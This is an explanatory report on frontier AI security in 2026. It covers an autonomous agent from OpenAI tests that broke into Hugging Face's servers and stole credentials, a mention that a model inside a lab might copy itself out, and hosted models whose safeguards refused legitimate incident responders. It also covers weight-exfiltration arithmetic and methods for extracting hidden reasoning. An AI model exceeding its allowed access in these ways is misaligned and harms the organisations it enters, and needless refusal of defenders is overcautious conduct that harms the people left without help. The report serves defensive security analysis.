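In July 2026 Hugging Face found an intruder in its internal systems. It was an autonomous AI agent, later traced to tests at OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agent stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events.

The security team first tried to reconstruct the attack using leading models from commercial providers, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models had to read the attacker's commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

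The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. They used it to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours rather than the usual days. Running the model themselves also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

Hugging Face stressed that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves. This is sensible advice for a company with its own AI hardware and staff, but a small hospital may have neither. It would then have to depend on an outside firm or on a hosted model that might refuse to help.

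Trusted access could prevent some of these refusals. Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers responding to attacks and analysing malware, so a company that joined in advance might get the help Hugging Face wanted. A company that applied during an attack could wait up to two days if Anthropic met its target, and the attack would continue in the meantime. Anthropic also warns approved users that its safeguards will still block some permitted work.

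Hugging Face's substitute, GLM-5.2, was good enough for reading logs. A restriction will hurt defenders more when they need something only the best models can do, such as finding a subtle flaw in an operating system before an attacker does. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes that it was politically awkward for an American company to turn to a Chinese model to investigate an attack by American models.

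### Who should choose the trusted users?

The case for restricting access to a model is strongest when the model is new. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without adequate safeguards, criminals would have got it on the same day as the people who maintain browsers and operating systems. Giving access to organisations whose software runs on hundreds of millions of machines is a quick way to protect many people who will never use the model.

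*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access. Its main objection is that the companies answer to no one for how they set them. It asks who sets the tiers, "on what published criteria", and what people who are excluded can do about it. It adds that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access they have been given.

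Anthropic's October rules list in detail the evidence needed for each tier, and an applicant who fails can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic also decides the second application, and the rules mention no appeal to anyone else. In April, the company had suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large security projects of this kind.

The criteria favour organisations that are already well protected. Banks usually have background checks, controlled devices and certified testers, but volunteer software projects rarely do, even though many companies may depend on their code. Independent researchers can join only the lowest tier, so even skilled ones cannot get Anthropic's permission to develop exploits as part of a test. These rules probably reduce leaks, but they also exclude some of the people who are best at finding flaws.

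Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth with the US government, so American officials help decide which foreign operators can test their power grids with the least restricted version. This worries other countries, and RUSI expects those that are excluded to turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

Commercial motives complicate the companies' safety claims. According to Forlini, OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing" in April, and less than five months later OpenAI restricted Astra because of its hacking abilities. Willison also recognizes that calling a model too dangerous to release attracts publicity, but he quotes the Firefox results as evidence that Mythos Preview really was different.

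A restricted model is harder for outsiders to check. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) compared Anthropic's published examples to a "highlight reel". Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but Anthropic had not shown how often the unfiltered model reported flaws that did not exist. Later outside tests supported the claim about writing exploits but did less to settle how many false alarms a defender would have to sort through.

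Access is also worth money to the companies that have it. In August OpenAI allowed firms including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to build its restricted models into their security products and services. The last three were also launch partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI's arrangement extends protection to customers who could not pass the vetting themselves, but they have to buy it from a firm that did. Smaller security companies without access have to compete with those firms.

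## Can model weights be kept from theft?

The Discord group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview did not obtain its weights. Someone who copies a model's weights escapes every control that runs on the developer's servers and can remove the trained refusals, as people do with open-weight models, so *A* rises to *C* for the thief.

The thief also avoids most of the cost of building a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model takes computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief must also know the model's architecture, meaning how its calculations fit together, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

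After a theft, the developer can patch the flaw that let the thief in, but it can't delete the stolen weights or find out how many more copies exist. The main limit on the harm is that the stolen model becomes outdated, because the thief gets none of the developer's later training. However, better elicitation may still improve the copy.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, including unpatched software, bribed employees and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SLs) based on which attackers each should usually stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

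| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, access for selected staff only, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers and never on laptops, logs of all access, outside break-in tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them, two independent layers of defence |
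| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Separate hardware with a physical cap on outgoing data, a security team of about 100, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network cut off from the outside world, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after all the others had failed.

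In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It gave no date but said some of the work could take years. Its experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper half of the table is therefore much more speculative than the lower half.

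An industry task force has since set a target of 2028 or 2029 for SL5. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft aims to let companies switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which requires starting now on buildings and chips that take years to develop.

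RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, in which a processor keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area of its own hardware, but in 2024 the technology was not ready for production use on AI chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks on the hardware.

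### What the developers promise

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's April 2026 policy, reports that Google now sets a standard of "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. This is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

Anthropic uses its own scale, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that the company was applying the ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4. The policy at the time required Anthropic to be "highly protected" against non-state attackers trying to steal weights. That sounds close to RAND's SL3, but SL3 also covers insiders. The same month as the announcement, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insider working under a state's control. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog commentary on the February 2026 rewrite, interprets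 the new version as covering insiders again. The rewrite also mentions RAND's SL4, but as a recommendation for the whole industry.

OpenAI's policy requires security controls for models that reach its High threshold. In an essay for the think tank IFP, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, criticised OpenAI for committing to no concrete measures or benchmarks. Nevo also criticised Google for stopping at SL2, which Google later changed to SL2+.

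Neither SL2+ nor ASL-3 is designed to stop a leading intelligence agency. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company meets its own standard, because publishing the details of its defences would help attackers.

### How long a copy would take

Model weights are much larger than most things hackers steal. Suppose that a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB), a size that RAND said some leading models had already reached by 2024. If *M* is the size of the file and *r* is the rate at which data can leave the building, copying it out takes

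*t* = *M*/*r*.

A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 GB per second, so copying 1 TB of model weights takes about 13 minutes. For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that limits all outgoing data to about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, the limit would be 50 GB a year, and the copy would take 20 years.

A thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but a model can still work fairly well with its weights rounded to four bits, which cuts the file to 250 GB. In some designs, according to RAND, a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises developers to set the cap as if the file were a tenth of its real size or less, which here means at most 5 GB a year.

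| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 50 GB a year | At 5 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes | 20 years | 200 years |
| All weights, rounded to four bits | 250 GB | 3 minutes | 5 years | 50 years |
| A quarter of the rounded weights | 62.5 GB | 50 seconds | 15 months | 12.5 years |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns more generally that better compression erodes the protection that size provides.

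A cap this tight is hard to combine with selling access to the model. A service that sends its customers 10 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send 40 GB a day and use up the looser annual allowance in 30 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes this heavy legitimate traffic as the attacker's main advantage, since a thief could try to hide stolen data in it. The defender's advantages are that the weights are large and the model's normal output is fairly predictable.

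RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought a developer could impose them with little harm to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests a partial solution. Ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer that compresses its answers can set a tighter limit without cutting off its customers. In a stricter version, the most capable model sends only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full reply.

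A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive, and a 1,000 GB drive fits in a pocket.

### Insiders

RAND's SL2 does not cover insider threats, though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Its experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious danger but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the number had to fall to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

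RAND's SL3 deals with this by limiting what each person can do. At most 20 people can make copies of the weights. Up to 50 can work with them freely on computers cut off from any network, in a room where nobody can bring in or take out a storage device. Up to 100 can run their own programs on the weights through a connection with limited output. In RAND's example, 50 approved accounts can each output 1 GB a month, so one researcher would need 83 years to copy the example model. If all 50 conspired, they could take the full file in 20 months and the four-bit version in five, so the limit on accounts matters as much as the quota.

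According to *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, developers still sometimes keep weights on researchers' laptops. RAND rules this out at SL2 and above.

Anthropic's plans from October 2024 were stricter. Access to weights would be temporary, and staff would need a stated reason, another employee's approval and a physical security key. The company also planned to leave fake weights on its systems as traps. RAND recommends such traps but notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

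Colleagues can help detect insider threats. According to a US Defense Department report cited by RAND, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases in which employees were convicted of taking data. Vetting staff also matters, but Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can do it well enough to counter a state, which can threaten an employee's family as well as offer money. They also count AI models as possible insiders, since a model working inside the company might try to copy itself to somewhere outside.

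### What has happened so far

The best-known leak of a leading model's weights was that of Meta's language model LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers whom it approved case by case. In March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies of the full weights soon spread through file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop reported. Meta could not get them back. The leak required no hacking. Anyone Meta had approved could have passed the file on, which is the weakness Solaiman saw in gated downloads.

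RAND identifies "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. One was LLaMA, and the other was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

Two cases arose in autumn 2026 at companies with much more to protect. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer is charged with secretly installing a recorder. Officials say the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology. OpenAI found the device plugged into the back of a television on 30 September, and the FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, according to Radar Digital's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer over listening device in executive room* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had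 pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

A microphone can pick up staff discussing how a company trains its models, though not the weights themselves, which can take up a terabyte. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of this knowledge. A rival would still need the data and computing power to use it, so losing it does less immediate harm than losing the weights. But the loss is harder to prevent, because limits on outgoing data don't cover what people say in a meeting.

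The other case involved Cathedral, a security startup with links to Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in that software, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). They reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

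Getting into a sales or personnel system falls far short of copying a model, and the case doesn't show that Cathedral could have gone further. But an attacker who has read internal messages knows whom to impersonate and whom to bribe. The supplier's software also failed to meet RAND's SL3 requirement that every supplier with access to sensitive material be as secure as the developer.

The speed of the attack also suggests that RAND's table, which reflects what attackers could do in 2024, may be out of date. RAND associated large stocks of unknown software flaws with states, but Mythos Preview has since made such flaws much cheaper to find and exploit. If criminals get similar tools, a company may need SL4 measures to stop attackers whom RAND placed at SL3.

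### Would anyone know?

No developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. How reassuring this is depends on the chance that a theft would stay secret. Let *q* be the chance, before considering the silence, that a theft has happened, and *s* the chance that a theft would remain secret. Given that nobody has confirmed one, the chance that it happened is

*qs* / (*qs* + 1 − *q*).

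Suppose that *q* is 20%, an invented figure. The absence of reported thefts lowers the estimate to about 2% if only one theft in ten would stay secret, but only to about 18% if nine in ten would.

The value of *s* depends on the thief. Someone who wants the model to be free will publish it, as happened with LLaMA, and an extortionist has to contact the victim. The absence of such cases is good evidence that these kinds of thieves haven't succeeded. A state gains most by keeping quiet and running the model on its own computers, where the developer can't observe it. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and the most capable models are only months old.

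This makes the lack of a confirmed theft very weak evidence that current security could stop one, though it doesn't show that a state has stolen a leading model.

### Security against research speed

Stronger security slows research. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models, and for research into how they work internally, which is often safety research, gives the user full access to the weights and so does not meet SL3. At SL4, changes to the code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours for review, and the security team can veto product decisions. Under the SL5 draft, each store of weights must stay in a single building and large transfers must be made on encrypted drives, which may make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

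If only one company accepts these costs, it may fall behind its competitors. The IFP essay argues that the market provides too little security for this reason, and because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Anthropic's old policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other developers match them, since falling behind would be bad for safety.

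Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains a similar exception, which lets Google judge its security adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to models with comparable capabilities. This has some logic, because a thief who can't get one company's model may steal an equally good one from a company with weaker defences. But if every company measures its security against the others', none has to improve it.

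The IFP essay proposes that the US government build small, highly secure data centres, partly to house models in an emergency if developers discover only after training that they need protection. That would suit a model like Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability surprised its developer. Moving the weights would protect them from later theft, but it would not help if someone had already copied them during training or testing.

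## Can a model be copied through its own interface?

A developer can keep its weights secure and still give away part of what its model can do, because a rival can train another model on the model's answers. In this process, called distillation, the model that supplies the answers is the teacher and the one that learns from them is the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service. In the earlier sum, *A* contributes to *S*, because what a rival can get from a hosted model this month may be part of the rival's own model a few months later.

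### From questions to a trained student

The student's developer collects questions, such as programming jobs and maths problems. It sends them to the teacher, records the answers along with any reasoning the teacher shows, and discards the bad ones, for instance by running the code. It then fine-tunes the student to predict the recorded text. If *x* is a question and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the training minimises

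*L* = −Σ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁),

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote.

In the original form of distillation, the student learned from the probability the teacher assigned to every possible token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that this is impossible through an API, which gives a rival only the finished text.

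The teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever worked. It can write the practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that distilling R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, into smaller Qwen models took about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. This is a tiny fraction of the text used to train a model from scratch.

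| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

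Even small student models kept most of their performance on easier maths, but they lost much more on the harder tests. Broad knowledge is also difficult to pass on. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts. Epoch AI also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, so their scores can overstate their ability.

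*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that even a good set of recorded answers mostly gives the model trained on it a starting point. The big improvements come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. A lab that copies a model still has to build those tasks and pay for the computing.

### Why developers hide the reasoning

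Leading models write out long reasoning before they answer. A student model trained to copy one of them can often learn more from this reasoning than from the answer. If the answer to a competition problem is "204", the student learns almost nothing from the number, but three thousand tokens of reasoning show which approaches to try, how to check them and when to give up. Developers therefore show customers a summary of the reasoning or hide it altogether.

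Copiers have responded by trying to make the models reveal their hidden reasoning. Google found more than 100,000 prompts that seemed aimed at replicating the reasoning of its Gemini models, and said its systems recognised the attack in real time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a lab that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Hiding the reasoning makes copying harder and more expensive, but it clearly hasn't stopped it. A copier can also show a model a finished answer and ask it to write out reasoning that could have led there, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude. That reasoning may not match how the model really worked, but it is still usable training data.

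### What the American companies allege

OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions by disguising where their requests came from. Google (2026) reported frequent extraction attempts by private companies "all over the world", so the practice isn't limited to Chinese companies.

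Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell access through networks of false accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

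The September report describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs, including the original three.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, coding, tool use, computer use |
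| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning, grading answers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | Coding, tool use |
| Z.ai | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, later hacking |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days | Coding conversations |

The seventh, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies for training. The customers thought they were using a Chinese model.

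The counts are a poor measure of how much each company learned because they cover different periods and very different kinds of work. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

### What the accused companies reply

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment on OpenAI's memo. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no official statement from any of the three companies the day after Anthropic's post.

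The argument became more public in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3 and a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that the company had drawn on Claude Fable. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that a Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by training a leading model in 15 days. This timeline leaves out the three days in June when Fable 5 was available before the US government's order took it offline. It is still a good argument against the claim that K3 got most of its abilities from Fable, since nobody trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in two weeks. But Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, or answers from older Claude models before that.

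Another Moonshot executive attributed K3's performance to new model and training designs, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (Li, 2026). The same article reports that OpenAI's Dean Ball, while attacking the release of K3's weights, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to the lack of public evidence and to K3's technical innovations.

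In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as a sign of China's own ability, while American officials see it as a sign of copying.

In September three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further than Anthropic had. Their joint advisory on distillation (2026) called the practice the "core" of these companies' strategy and said that Moonshot had used significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's report describes attempts on Fable by Z.ai but none by Moonshot. The advisory also listed GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 months after both first appeared, so the claim can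 only apply to later versions. These problems are a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, though they don't refute it.

### How much of the progress it explains

In its April analysis, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet Chinese and open-weight models have stayed within months of the leading models. It considers three ways a poorer lab could compensate.

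A lab with less money could try to catch up by doing better research. Chinese labs have produced notable ideas, but testing ideas also takes computing power, and American labs pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The lab could also copy other labs' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But richer labs copy good ideas too, so copying does little to close the gap.

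Distillation gives more help to the lab with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that it could make computing power go several times as far, though probably not ten times. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of similar size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Olmo 3's developers also used other techniques, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. In a hypothetical case where distillation makes a lab's computing power go four times as far, a rival that started with ten times as much would still have an effective advantage of 2.5 times. A lab that wants only one narrow ability can save much more.

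Epoch AI calls its own evidence patchy. A lab that could copy the leaders should need fewer experiments, but Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their research computing on things other than final training runs. MiniMax spent a larger share on final training, as expected if it were copying, but Z.ai did not.

The size of each campaign also matters. Epoch AI uses a rough estimate of 10,000 tokens per exchange from Nathan Lambert of Interconnects. On that basis, MiniMax's February total was about 130 billion tokens, enough to improve a model noticeably. DeepSeek's was 1.5 billion, less than half of what it took to distil R1. February's figures therefore gave little support to the idea that DeepSeek depended on Claude, but September's, about 80 times as large, gave much more.

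Anthropic argues that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and that this strengthens the case for restricting chip exports, a policy it already supported. Its February post doesn't estimate how good the Chinese models would be without the copied data. Chinese sources also provide evidence that the practice is widespread. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs. But evidence that these outputs are used doesn't show how much they improve Chinese models. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from an American think tank that wants stronger protection against distillation, acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate China's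 own progress from gains through copying.

Distillation probably explains a substantial part of how labs with little computing power stay close to the leaders, but much less of how they build a model like K3. The Zyphra researcher thinks Chinese labs could pay experts in China to write similar training data, and distil because it is much cheaper. If so, ending distillation would slow these labs down and raise their costs without stopping them.

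### Defending a service that is for sale

A host can look for copying in its traffic. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic has seen tens of thousands of variations on one prompt arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. But honest customers also send repetitive requests in bulk. A retailer sorting 50,000 complaints may look like a lab collecting training examples, so Anthropic also looks for signs that connect accounts to a reseller or a particular organisation.

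Checking users' identities should help, but a thriving market helps people evade the checks. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes sellers who supply Chinese customers with foreign phone numbers and fake IDs, or recruit people in poor countries to pass checks in person. Customers pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because the resellers also sell records of the conversations to AI labs. Students and programmers who just want to use Claude therefore help to finance the copying. Nothing in an ordinary coding request shows that someone will later sell the answer, and *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that purchased conversations are harder to stop than direct copying campaigns.

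Hosts can also limit what the answers reveal. Anthropic summarises Claude's reasoning and has stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Copiers had used such edits to expose the reasoning. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. That would spoil the copiers' training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

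Companies share signs of copying because a campaign spread over several providers may look small to each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Fudan University. Sharing also matters because copiers look for the provider with the weakest safeguards. When Z.ai wanted training data on hacking, it gave up on Fable, whose safeguards kept interfering, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

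Defences against distillation conflict with the business of selling access. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. The surest defence is to sell to very few people, and Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. But a company that restricted every model this way would lose most of its sales.

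By late November the defences seemed to be having some effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic were helping to delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. New US limits on renting chips abroad arrived the same month, so nobody can yet tell how much of the delay the blocks caused.

### Abilities without the safeguards

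A student model's developer chooses which of the teacher's answers to train it on, and can discard refusals because they are useless as examples of good programming. The teacher's classifiers, monitoring and account bans stay on the host's servers. Anthropic therefore says that its safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2, but users can remove them if the developer publishes the weights.

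Blocking dangerous questions doesn't fully prevent dangerous abilities from spreading either. Anthropic reports that distillation can help a student model acquire abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. Anthropic gives no figures, and the claim is easier to believe for hacking than for biology, which depends more on specific facts.

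A White House memo in April said that models distilled without permission do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. A distilled model can surpass the original at a particular task if its developer trains it further on that task, and the original's developer has no control over that training.

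## How soon does the same ability appear elsewhere?

Distillation is a shortcut, but a developer can also catch up by training a comparable model itself, which gets cheaper every year. As substitutes improve, *S* in the earlier sum approaches *C*, so the capability lag limits how long withholding a model can matter.

### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper

Training costs fall because chips perform more calculations per dollar and because better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs for testing image recognition. Training a program to classify them with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

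"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" models performance as a function of what a developer spends on computing for training. That function improves over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance each year. The richest developers benefit from that too, so they keep reaching new abilities first while older ones spread.

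Suppose that a rich developer spends $100 million on a training run every year and a smaller rival spends $10 million. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing needed for a fixed result on ImageNet halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the computing that AI chips gave per dollar doubled about every two years. At these rates, the cost of a fixed result falls each year by a factor of 2^(12/9) × 2^(12/24), or about 3.6. If the same rates applied to the ability in question, the rival might match the developer's result about 1.8 years later.

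| Years later | Cost of matching the rich developer's first model | What the rival's $10 million would have cost at the start | What the rich developer's $100 million would have cost at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $28 million | $36 million | $356 million |
| 2 | $8 million | $127 million | $1,270 million |

If *R* is the ratio between the budgets and *g* is the yearly gain in efficiency, the rival matches the first model after

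*t* = log *R* / log *g*

years, which here is 1.8 years, or 22 months. By then the rich developer is training models that would have cost $1 billion at the start. The history of GPT-3 fits this rate fairly well. It cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match it for a tenth of the price.

Leading open-weight models now catch up much faster than that, perhaps partly because efficiency has improved faster for language models than it did for image classifiers, or because the gap in budgets is less than tenfold. Distillation also helps. In the earlier hypothetical case, it reduced a tenfold computing advantage to 2.5-fold, which would cut the lag in this example to about nine months. If the rival also doubled its budget every year, the lag would be under six months.

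The performance effect protects a leader less when extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. Some kinds of misuse may be similar. A gang that only wants to break into badly maintained office networks can use any model good enough for that, even if the leading developers have far better ones.

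### How far behind open-weight models are at hacking

The most detailed public comparison is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. The institute gave models 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Models had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The models in each comparison also performed about equally when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks.

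AISI also ran the models ten times each on The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few simulated networks. A model with the hacking skill for the next step may also stall because it can't sustain a long plan. From both tests, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

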